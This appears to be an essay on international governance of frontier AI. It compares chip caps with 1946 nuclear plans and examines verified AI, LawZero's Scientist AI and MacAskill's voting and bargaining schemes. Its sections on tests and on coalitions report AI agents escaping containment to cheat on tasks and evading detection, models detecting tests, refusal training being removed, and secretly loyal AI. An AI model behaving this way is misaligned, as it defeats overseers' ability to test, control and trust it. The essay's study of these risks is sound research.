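But a cap leaves the chips in private hands, while the Atomic Development Authority would also have controlled the uranium. Data centres could lawfully own thousands of chips for permitted work, so inspectors would have to find out whether they were also using them unlawfully. The consultants thought that kind of inspection was hopeless. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is closer to their solution, because it would put most frontier chips in supervised sites. But uranium had little commercial use in 1946, while companies across the economy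 already depend on AI chips.

The line between safe and dangerous AI also needs a firmer basis than denaturing had. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often train it to stop refusing. A consortium that shared such a model because it seemed harmless would repeat the consultants' mistake.

Sequencing matters just as much for AI. The consultants wanted the United States to be relatively secure if their plan collapsed, and every other member would want the same for itself. Zaidi and Dafoe think a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find in 1946 if the powers had been equal in both conventional and nuclear arms. With AI, governments could open comparable data centres at the same time, before anyone handed over a model. They would do better to start while no country was far ahead.

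The accounting that helps protect nuclear material has no equivalent for model weights. Inspectors can detect a large theft of uranium by measuring what is left, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original untouched. Khan's theft is a closer comparison because he took information. But Pakistan still needed years to build and run the centrifuges, whereas a stolen model is ready to run.

This also weakens the consultants' answer to the risk of seizure. Baruch thought a government that seized an atomic plant might need a year to make a bomb, which would give others some time to respond. A government that seized a finished AI model might need only days to start using it. Keeping copies of the model in several countries would preserve the balance between members, but the copies would be harder to guard, as would MAGIC's fallback network of laboratories.

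A consortium could instead follow Eurodif by keeping a model's weights in one place and letting members use the model remotely. Members would then need some assurance that the host could not cut off their access. France's partners in Eurodif needed similar assurance after Iran's experience.

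## What would the project build, and how could it show that the result is safe?

A model could be unsafe to run even if its weights were well guarded. Whoever had to approve the consortium's next system would want a definition of "safe" and evidence that the system met it. The consortium could test the system, confine it to narrow tasks, build it without goals of its own, prove that its behaviour would stay within stated limits, or combine these approaches. Proof is the most demanding standard, and MAGIC's plan relies on it.

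### Tests, narrow tools and AI without goals

AI companies already test their models by setting them tasks and trying to provoke bad behaviour. This finds many faults, but no set of tests covers every situation. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. Bengio won the Turing Award and founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that works on safer AI.

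Tests also work badly on a model that recognises them and behaves differently, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that models can do this. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models read a passage, then asked them which sentence the disturbance had affected. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitates a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training or in use.

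Narrow tools are easier to trust. A program that only predicts protein shapes cannot deceive its operators, who can check its predictions against laboratory results. Someone could still use it to gain dangerous knowledge.

LawZero is trying to build an AI without goals. Such an AI could be general, but it would only answer questions and would have no interest in how people used the answers.

Verified AI is AI for which someone has proved or bounded a stated safety property within an explicit model of the world. Engineers do something similar when they calculate that a bridge will carry a given load. They calculate with equations for steel and wind, and the result applies to the actual bridge only because those equations describe real bridges well.

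### From a world model to a plan

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture is an attempt to do this for a very powerful AI. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he wrote as davidad, proposes separating three tasks that a single neural network often does at once: understanding the world, making plans and acting. The result would be more like an agency staffed by many people and programs than a single agent.

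The project would first build a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. Language models close to AGI would write most of it, drawing on about two million scientific papers, and human experts would check it line by line. The model would cover many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, but would not simulate them all at once. As Kolly and Segerie explain, a robot in a room needs a model of chemistry only if someone there is running a chemical experiment.

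People would then write safety specifications, which state formally what the AI must not do or must ensure. Other language models would help to express people's wishes in the language of the world model. They would also hunt for cases in which a plan met every specification and people were still unhappy with the result. (States would have to bargain over the specifications, which is a problem of its own.)

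Most specifications would be prohibitions, because the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, not to capture everything people value. Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, without understanding music. He would express many of the prohibitions as boundaries that the AI may not cross, such as the one around a person's body. Under these rules, the AI could protect people from violence and pandemics. It probably couldn't cure cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary, so members hoping for new medicines might be disappointed.

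An AI would then search for a plan by practising inside the world model, and training would reward it for meeting the specifications. Google DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero already plans in roughly this way, but it learns its own world model, which nobody designed for people to read.

The developers would not have to trust this search, because a separate program, the model checker, would examine how the plan could unfold in the world model and try to prove an upper limit on the chance of breaking each specification. Other AI systems could suggest where to look, and a bad suggestion might slow the checker down but could not make it accept a false proof.

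Time-limited AI systems would carry out an approved plan. In Kolly and Segerie's example, a high-level system might have a week, while the small agents that write a piece of code or move a robot arm might have a minute each. Training would penalise any system that kept going after its time ran out. The limit acts as a shutdown timer, which is easier to design than a shutdown button that the AI never learns to resist. If the results were bad, people could delete the high-level system and start again. But Dalrymple himself suggests that the top-level limit might be several decades, and a mistaken plan could do a lot of damage in that time.

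### A guarantee for a power grid

Scientists disagree about many aspects of how the world works, so the world model would be a collection of models. With ordinary probability, someone would have to estimate how likely each model is to be right. Dalrymple's design avoids this by requiring the guarantee to hold in whichever model is worst for the plan, though each model can still contain its own probabilities. The underlying theory, infra-Bayesianism, represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions. In 2023 one of its inventors, Vanessa Kosoy, estimated that only three people fully understood the main articles on it.

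Suppose an AI controller runs a power grid, and the specification is to avoid a blackout for one week. The checker proves that the chance of failure is at most 0.0002 if demand follows past years, 0.0005 in an unusually cold winter, and 0.001 if many households charge their cars at once. The guarantee is the highest of these bounds, 0.001, because it holds whichever of the three models is right.

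The proof does not apply if real demand fits none of the models it covers. Suppose engineers put the chance of that at 1%. The proof does not rule out the controller failing every time in that case, so the upper limit on the overall risk rises to about 0.011, eleven times the guaranteed limit. More than nine tenths of that figure comes from the case the proof does not cover.

| Demand models in the set | Guaranteed limit on failure in a week |
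|---|---|
| Past years, cold winter | 0.0005 |
| Past years, cold winter, mass car charging | 0.001 |
| The same three and a severe heatwave, with a bound of 0.03 | 0.03 |

Adding a model to the set can never lower the stated risk. A larger set is more likely to include an accurate one, but if it grows too large, no useful plan will pass. The developer also has an incentive to omit models that raise the stated risk. Leaving out car charging, for example, would halve that figure without making the grid any safer. An outside reviewer should probably spend more time on the list of models than on the proof.

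The guarantee also covers only one week. If the controller ran for a year with the same limit on each week's risk, the limit on the year's risk would be about 5%.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann describes a partial remedy. A monitor could compare incoming readings with the mathematical model, and a backup controller could take over if they didn't match. This would work well for a grid if engineers noticed the mismatch in time. It would help much less with a plan whose harm appeared years later or could not be undone.

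### What has to be true

The architecture depends on hypotheses that Dalrymple states separately. People and AI must be able to write a world model that people can understand and that is accurate enough for the job. There must be specifications that people can understand, that an AI can meet, and that would make humanity's survival very likely if met. Checking plans against those specifications must become practical soon enough for major developers to switch to the method. Dalrymple is most confident in the last hypothesis, that training can produce systems that respect their time limits.

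He finds all of them plausible. If one is false, he expects people to discover this before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

This seems right about checking, because if the checker cannot find a proof, nobody gets a guarantee and the system stays off. It is less convincing about the world model and the specifications. If the demand model is missing, the proof still succeeds, and the certificate looks the same as it would if the world model were complete.

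A commenter explaining the proposal under Dalrymple's post raised a related worry, that a powerful search will find anything that satisfies the formal statement, including a plan that exploits whatever the statement leaves out. The hope is that at least one model in the set would represent the resulting harm, so the plan would fail in the worst case. Choosing such a set would be very difficult. Kolly and Segerie could not say how much of the biosphere and human civilisation it would need to include.

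### What machine-checked proofs change

The hypothesis about checking has gained the most support since 2023. That year, Kolly and Segerie noted that verification had progressed from networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 to networks of a million in 2022, but checks on AI systems that take actions were still limited to simple environments.

AI systems now find long proofs and write them in languages such as Lean, in which a small trusted program checks every step. Readers don't have to trust the AI, because the program rejects any wrong step. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists several recent results, including a new bound on an old problem about the zeta function, which an AI system obtained on its own, and a verified 91,000-line library on gaps between prime numbers. The paper concludes that verification used to be a burden and now makes developers more productive.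 Its evidence comes from one specialist working with many AI agents, and the paper does not claim that others would get the same result.

AI is also helping to verify software. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic used its AI agent on a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The agent fixed bugs and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Dalrymple notes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof is much harder to game than a test, because the code must be correct in every case, not just those someone thought to try.

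None of this shows that a model fits the world. Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a theorem about a power grid is about someone's description of the grid.

Writing the specification is also still difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that AI usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong when it translates plain language into formal statements. Checking a plan against a statement with the wrong meaning gives false assurance. In one of the studies, an agent did not reliably finish its task safely even when most of its unsafe actions were blocked. The survey found no method that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while leaving the system useful.

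Human reading is now the limiting step. *AI with Authority* also mentions 986,000 lines of formal economics written by AI. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need nearly three years of full-time work to read it once. So Ammann wants tools that direct people to the specifications and assumptions, since they can leave almost everything else to the checker.

Proofs would still be valuable to an international project because every member could check a certificate on its own computers, without trusting the consortium's staff or other members. Members would also need evidence that the proof applied to the system actually in use. Ammann suggests that existing work on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, could help when a developer has secrets to protect.

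### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, hired Dalrymple to pursue these ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI. In 2024 he wrote that the programme's thesis had largely replaced his early draft.

ARIA's original programme came close to what a consortium would need. It aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers".

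ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple said ARIA would more likely than not have chosen nobody, because he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the needed skills. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to mathematical tools. It later cancelled the next funding round for physical applications and turned towards cybersecurity. It said rapid progress had disproved its assumption that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available.

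Ammann, who has taken over as director while Dalrymple stays on as an adviser, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

The best demonstration of verified software predates the programme. About a decade ago, DARPA, the American military research agency, had attackers test verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the components withstood the attacks. ARIA's work on physical systems is at an earlier stage. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified and validated promising uses. This is useful groundwork, but it is not yet an AI running a supply chain within proven limits. The University of Oxford (2025) announced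 another project to provide quantitative guarantees for AI that handles business processes, which are much narrower in scope than the world as a whole.

The rest is still planned. ARIA is spending £22 million of the programme's £59 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It also intends to release an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents could use to produce verified work. The programme ends in late 2027.

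These aims are more achievable than the old ones, but they would do less for a consortium. Verified software could help to protect the model's weights from theft or keep an AI agent inside its container, but it would not show that the agent was safe to let out.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero aims to remove the AI's reasons for misbehaving. Bengio and colleagues think current training can give models hidden goals, both when models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and when developers then reward them for answers that people like.

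Scientist AI would change both parts of that training. The data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a blogger wrote that a medicine was poisonous, the system would learn that the blogger had written this, and would have to judge whether it was true as part of explaining why the blogger wrote it. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happened after people acted on it. Otherwise, a system that predicted a run on a bank might learn that announcing the prediction helped it come true.

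Before releasing any answer from the system, separate code would use the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of specified harms. It would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

The paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. As an invented example, if at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

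The case for safety depends on *R* and *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small, because training never rewards harm. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a measurement. *C* could be large if some feature that training favours happened to correlate with danger.

The result also has the same gap as the guarantee for the power grid. It measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing the training data, and that reasoner would also miss a hazard that the data gave no sign of. The paper excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last exclusion may matter most to a consortium, because its members would probably want AI that can act for them, and a thief could turn a stolen predictor into an agent.

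LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that accuracy and safety do not trade off. If that is true, the alignment tax on prediction might be small. But companies sell agents because agents carry out tasks, so a system that only predicts would still be at a disadvantage in that market.

So far LawZero has published mostly theory. Its experiment with disturbed language models used existing systems, not Scientist AI. The safety paper describes what labelling claims and facts must achieve but does not provide a finished method. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals, which is more confidence than this evidence alone would justify.

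LawZero now has the computing resources to test that. NVIDIA donated them in July 2026, and LawZero (2026) plans to use them to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail for other companies' models, and a wholly new model is only a "maybe".

Canada and Germany are paying for much of the next stage. In February 2026 the two governments had named LawZero's work only as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). By September they had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), more than twice the budget of Safeguarded AI. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.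 The governments are jointly funding AI that is meant to be safe by design, but they are doing so through a non-profit and have not created a laboratory of their own or closed any existing ones.

### Could a bounded system end the danger?

Dalrymple designed his architecture to help end the acute risk period, when some actor could use advanced AI to cause a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. A system that ended this period largely by itself would need enormous power. In his post, Dalrymple imagines an early phase in which the system builds "planetary-scale infrastructure".

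Critics doubt that a system could do so much and still have provable limits. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post asks how anyone could prove that a highly efficient, AI-designed robot factory is safe, and regards something like this as close to the minimum that would make the AI useful. But in a later review, one of the post's authors still thought that no other plan could produce an AI powerful enough to end the danger.

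Dalrymple is optimistic about finding specifications that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie reply that a system with so much influence might have to rely on those specifications for decades, which could be risky.

If a working ban had already stopped dangerous training elsewhere, the consortium's system would not have to end the acute risk period by itself. It could do limited jobs, such as running a power grid or securing the software in data centres, and each safety guarantee would need to cover only one system for a short time. Verified AI is therefore much more plausible as a project under a ban than as a substitute for one.

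The sceptical commenter also disputes Dalrymple's estimate that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, finding it "very implausible" that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make.

Whether this is feasible depends largely on how big the world model has to be. Dalrymple points to Google's code, which he says has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people. If a world model had one billion lines and three experts read each of them at 200 lines an hour, the review would take 15 million hours, or about 830 full-time experts for ten years. At 200,000 Swiss francs per expert per year, the annual cost would be about a seventh of what CERN's members pay. On these assumptions Dalrymple's estimate is not absurd. But reviewing a model ten times as long over the same period would cost more each year than CERN's whole budget. The estimate also leaves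 out the computing power needed to check plans against the model, one of the commenter's main doubts.

The commenter wanted small prototypes early, to find out whether the approach works at all. A consortium could build them under the compute cap and learn what a guarantee for one real grid costs before paying for anything larger. ARIA's cancelled round of physical applications might have supplied some of that evidence.

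## Who would control the project and its AI?

Even with a perfect proof that an AI meets its specification, someone would still have to decide what the specification says, when the next training run starts and who may use the finished system. Governments could vote on these questions, with votes in proportion to their investment. They could also bargain over what the AI may do and use a formula to choose the compromise. The most detailed voting scheme would give the United States control over nearly everything, and under one version of its rules the United States could rewrite the treaty alone. Bargaining would protect minorities better, but nobody has settled who would take part or how much weight each party would have.

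### "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed plan is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026. MacAskill left it unfinished, does not plan to continue it, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. But he includes numbers and a draft treaty, so readers can test the plan.

Nine states would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the world's chipmakers depend on companies in those countries. Taiwan matters at least as much to chipmaking, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later as an ordinary member. He assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder.

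Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The limit is a thousand times MAGIC's cap and about twice the estimated compute of Grok 4, so it would not affect most existing AI. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

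The project would hire one or more private companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI, and would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the training limit and do not attack members, whether or not they join. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies could buy some of it, but only countries would get votes.

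### What 52% can decide

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone, as MacAskill intends. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries would have real influence over a few decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day. This should make the plan less bureaucratic and easier for Washington to accept. MacAskill concedes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that the arrangement under-represents most of the world's people, but he thinks it may still be the best one the United States would agree to.

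Major decisions would need two thirds of the vote. These include choosing the company, releasing a model's weights, deploying a model, excluding a would-be member and amending the treaty. Members would also need two thirds to set limits on the AI's constitution, the written principles its developers train it to follow. MacAskill wants those limits to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

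The list omits some important decisions, such as starting a training run, approving an outside run above 10²⁷ FLOP or changing that limit. The United States could apparently make these decisions alone, within a general safety policy that members would approve by a two-thirds vote and that could restrict training. The list also leaves unclear whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project. If it does not, an AI that does research could spend months helping to build its successor before the other members got a vote.

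### Testing the two-thirds rule

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The other founders together hold 15 points, so it would need almost all of their votes or some support from countries outside the founding group.

But companies' shares would carry no votes, and unsold shares presumably wouldn't either. Suppose the rule means two thirds of the equity that can vote, and the 23% is either unsold or held by companies. The founders and the countries in good standing would then hold the other 77%. The United States' 52% would be 67.5% of the voting equity, enough to pass every major decision alone.

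The draft treaty doesn't specify whether the reserved 10% of equity carries votes, and it may well not. MacAskill would give board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and if every country qualified for the reserved equity, even India would receive only about 0.9%. If the reserved equity has no votes, the American share of the vote would be even larger.

| Who can vote | Points of voting equity | American share | Can the United States reach two thirds alone? |
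|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that have bought all 23% | 100 | 52% | No |
| Founders, and countries that have bought all 23% | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If the reserved shares vote, countries would have to buy only a little over 1% of the project's equity to bring the United States below two thirds. If they don't, countries would have to buy more than 11%, nearly half of everything on sale, competing with some of the richest companies in the world. Either way, the United States would be strongest before any shares were sold, which is when members would choose the company and agree on the first limits to the constitution.

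Members could instead require two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, which would prevent the United States from ever passing a major decision alone. But if only the founders could vote, they would hold 67% of the equity and need 66.7%, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block the rest. The definition of "two thirds" would therefore determine whether the United States could make major decisions alone or nine founders could each veto them.

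A second condition in MacAskill's summary of the plan would solve most of this. At least two thirds of the nine founding members, or six countries, would also have to agree to a major decision. The United States would need five partners to pass a major decision, and any four founders could block one. The four chip-supply countries could do so together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

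The draft treaty at the end of the same document omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote. Forethought's footnotes do not explain the difference, which is probably a slip in a rough draft. The slip would be serious if the treaty were signed as drafted, because amending the treaty is a major decision, so a United States with 67.5% of the vote could change the rules on its own.

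Forethought's history of Intelsat shows that important decisions required votes beyond the American share, so the United States always needed other members' support, however large its share was. A treaty for AGI could include the same rule in one sentence.

Even with the founders' consent, the other members could only block decisions, because they would never hold more than 48% of the vote. They could not slow the project down, dismiss its management or order any action against the United States for breaking the rules. MacAskill therefore adds physical checks. He would split the encrypted weights among the founders and give each founder a kill switch, though he concedes that the United States might not accept the switches.

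### Bargaining over what the AI may do

A country that loses a vote may get nothing. Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture has a procedure meant to leave every party with something.

In davidad's original post, training would produce many possible plans, each giving different weight to the wishes of the people and groups with a stake in the AI. A program called a bargaining solver would work out how good each plan was for each stakeholder and choose one that was Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The stakeholders would then compare the chosen plan with what was likely to happen without it, and decide whether to go ahead.

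Pareto-optimality alone rules out very little. A plan that gives everything to one country can be Pareto-optimal, because any change would hurt that country. The solver needs a further rule, and the best-known candidate comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each party has a fallback, the outcome it would get if the talks failed. Nash's rule is to choose the plan with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

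Suppose two parties must choose among three plans for a joint AI. The numbers are invented and show how much each party values each plan. The first party's fallback is always worth 0.

| Plan | Value to first party | Value to second party | Sum | Product of gains if second party's fallback is 0 | Product of gains if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | Second party refuses |
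| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | **20** | 5 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 9 | 14 | **8** |

If the first party had 52% of the votes, it would choose A. An official who wanted only the largest total would also choose A. The Nash rule picks B because the product of the two gains is small whenever either gain is small.

The Nash rule also suits governments that measure success differently, because its result does not depend on the units each one uses. If the second party had expressed all its values in units a tenth the size, they would be 10, 40 and 70. C would then have the largest sum, although nobody's wishes had changed. The Nash rule would still select B, because multiplying every product by ten does not change their order.

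The fallbacks strongly affect which option the rule selects. If the second party's fallback rises from 0 to 3, it would rather walk away than accept A, and the rule selects C instead of B. A state could get a better deal by improving its prospects outside the project, for example by building its own data centres. A ban on outside development would reduce this incentive, but it would also lower the fallback of whichever country could best build AGI alone, which today would probably be the United States. One way to compensate that country is to guarantee it a majority of the votes.

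Parties could also gain by lying about how much they value each option. If the second party claimed that B was worth only 1 to it, the products for A, B and C with both fallbacks at 0 would be 9, 5 and 14. The rule would choose C, and the second party would receive 7 instead of 4. Diplomats already exaggerate, but under this rule the exaggerated values would directly determine the choice. Inspectors can verify the number of chips but not how much a government really dislikes a plan.

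### Has Dalrymple chosen the Nash rule?

Dalrymple has experimented with the Nash rule but has not committed to it. In his original post, he asked for a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution without naming a rule. The next year, Turan, Collins and colleagues, in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, called automated Nash bargaining "a promising approach". Dalrymple helped write the roadmap and had already produced code for the two-party case. In October 2024, ARIA was still asking researchers which bargaining or voting methods would best handle irreconcilable differences. It has since funded a team at the University of Warwick, one of its six working on how society should govern such systems, to study ways to combine people's preferences about safety.

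Dalrymple's code uses an unusual fallback called Random Dictator. If talks fail, one party, chosen at random, gets its favourite plan. In the example, an even draw between A and C would be worth 5.5 on average to the first party and 4 to the second. Plan B would give them 5 and 4, so the first party would prefer the draw. Bargaining would therefore achieve nothing, even though B looks like a sensible compromise.

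Allowing random draws can change the outcome even when the fallback is zero. In Dalrymple's proposal, the solver can randomise using a public source of random numbers that anyone can verify. Turan and colleagues likewise say that when there are only a few separate options, the solver should choose a probability of adopting each one. In the example, it would then replace B with a draw that has about a 44% chance of selecting A and a 56% chance of selecting C. On average, the draw is worth about 5.1 to the first party and 4.4 to the second, so both do better than under B.

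Using a draw to settle disagreements is mathematically sound but would probably be politically awkward. A government that lost a draw over what the world's most powerful AI may do would have to accept the result after it knew it had lost. Draws are easier to accept when parties bargain over many small plans, because their luck should even out. For a single plan that might last for decades, governments would probably insist on a definite compromise, even if it was slightly worse for everybody on average than a draw.

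### Who gets to bargain

The formula takes its list of parties as given, but deciding who belongs on that list is most of the political problem. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies or generations, and whether people not yet born would count. They also ask who would speak for each group and how anyone would measure its gains and losses. Dalrymple acknowledges in the same post that his approach must say something substantive about who gets high bargaining power. He mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities but does not choose between them.

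The list of parties can change the result even when nobody's wishes change. The second party in the example could be a bloc of two countries with identical values. If each country bargained separately, the bloc's gain would count twice. The products for A, B and C would become 9, 80 and 98, so the rule would select C instead of B. Governments would therefore have a reason to split into as many separate parties as the rules allowed.

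Weights can correct for this, but someone has to set them. A weighted Nash rule raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the gains together. If the first party had three times the weight of the second, the rule would choose A, the plan the first party would have imposed with a majority of votes. With twice the weight, the rule would still choose B. Bargaining can therefore protect smaller parties more than a vote does, but not if the larger party can set the weights.

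Dalrymple's review stage would also bring back voting, because his post suggests that a weighted majority might decide whether the solver's plan is ready to deploy. A majority that disliked a fair compromise could keep rejecting it until the solver offered one that was better for the majority. To prevent this, the treaty would have to specify what happens if a plan is rejected, and make that outcome unattractive to the majority as well.

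People would also need a way to tell the solver what they want. Turan and colleagues suggest starting with small public decisions, such as dividing a budget. Participants would name the features they care about, and the system would propose a way to measure each, such as a standard index of inequality for fairness. They would then move sliders to show how much each feature mattered, and watch the ranking of options change. This might work well for decisions about a city's parks, but it is much harder to imagine a foreign ministry using this method to state how much it values national survival.

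Dalrymple's ARIA programme thesis describes a related danger, that a method for making AI follow any specification exactly would also make it follow one that left out many of the people affected. Better verification makes this worse, because the AI would be less likely to depart from an unfair instruction. For this reason, ARIA included work on public deliberation in the programme, with £3.4 million for its first phase.

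A consortium could use both voting and bargaining. States could vote on matters such as budgets, staff and contractors, where a bad decision is easy to reverse, and bargain over the limits on the AI's behaviour, where a majority could do lasting harm to everyone else. Under MacAskill's plan, setting those limits is a major decision that requires the founders' consent, so some bargaining would happen anyway, through ordinary diplomacy rather than a formula.

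### Can a coalition restrain its leader?

MacAskill wants several governments in charge because he fears what a single government might do with superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. Whoever built AGI would have to decide whom it obeyed, and the obvious answer would be the project's own board. If the AI then took over AI research, progress might accelerate sharply, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. The project could then be the only one with superintelligence, and it might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly and disarm its rivals without bloodshed.

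Forethought treats this as one of several possibilities. Whether it happens depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and whether the project needs outside help to sustain it. If competitors soon caught up, control of the first project would matter much less.

Forethought argues that control by a coalition should be safer than control by a single state, because each member would fear the others and demand checks on their power. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a group is likely to be safer than one leader picked at random. If one government turned authoritarian, the others could resist it.

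This argument works well for decisions that other members can block. On everything else, a president with 52% of the vote has about as much control as one with a wholly national project, and the typical leader's good intentions protect nobody if that leader has no say. The clause requiring the founders' consent, which the draft treaty omits, therefore supports MacAskill's case for a coalition more than any other clause.

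Outsiders would also find a coalition harder to restrain. Forethought observes that other countries might stop a purely American project from dominating them by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They would have less chance against a coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain and more of the world's military power. Allies who join the project gain a vote but lose some of their ability to oppose it from outside, so if the vote turned out to be worthless, the world would be less safe than before they joined.

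The off-switches in the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would preserve some of that opposition. According to *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, they are meant partly in case the joint organisation itself becomes tyrannical.

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought defends this partly on the grounds that a global democracy isn't feasible, because the United States would have to give up too much power. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity would come from avoiding a dictator, since moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

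I would be the wrong measure, though, for a farmer in Nigeria who has no vote under either arrangement.

Counting in multiples measures how varied the represented values are, but it does not address the complaint that more than seven billion people would have no say.

Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. This is some reason to expect a coalition of democracies to be less authoritarian. But people who like a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one to control superintelligence.

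The weighted votes would also be fixed, because after AGI a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and one person, one vote would reward whichever country did so fastest. Forethought admits that fixed votes could eventually become badly out of proportion, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary. MacAskill's treaty requires permanent terms within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. But if an intelligence explosion took only a year or two, the temporary rules would govern all of it.

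### Monopoly, bureaucracy and error

Forethought's researchers disagree about whether to centralise at all. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concludes with great uncertainty that merging Western development into one project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power.

Competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell their best systems to keep their customers, which spreads the technology. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. With fewer outside experts to examine its models, someone inside could more easily train an AI to be secretly loyal to one person and then use it in a coup.

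A monopoly could adopt rules to reduce these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. But a monopoly may lose nothing by dropping such a rule, because it has no competitors to take its business. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

They were considering a project closely tied to the American government. A coalition would address part of their objection, because eight other governments could employ their own experts and ask awkward questions. The rest still applies, because customers would have only one supplier and nobody outside the project could build a comparable system to test its claims.

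MacAskill accepts that a coalition would probably be more bureaucratic than a purely American project. It might fall behind its rivals, or make a mistake that let an AI escape human control. With only one laboratory, there are fewer places where such a mistake could happen, but no competitor is likely to notice it. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, grants that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many developers.

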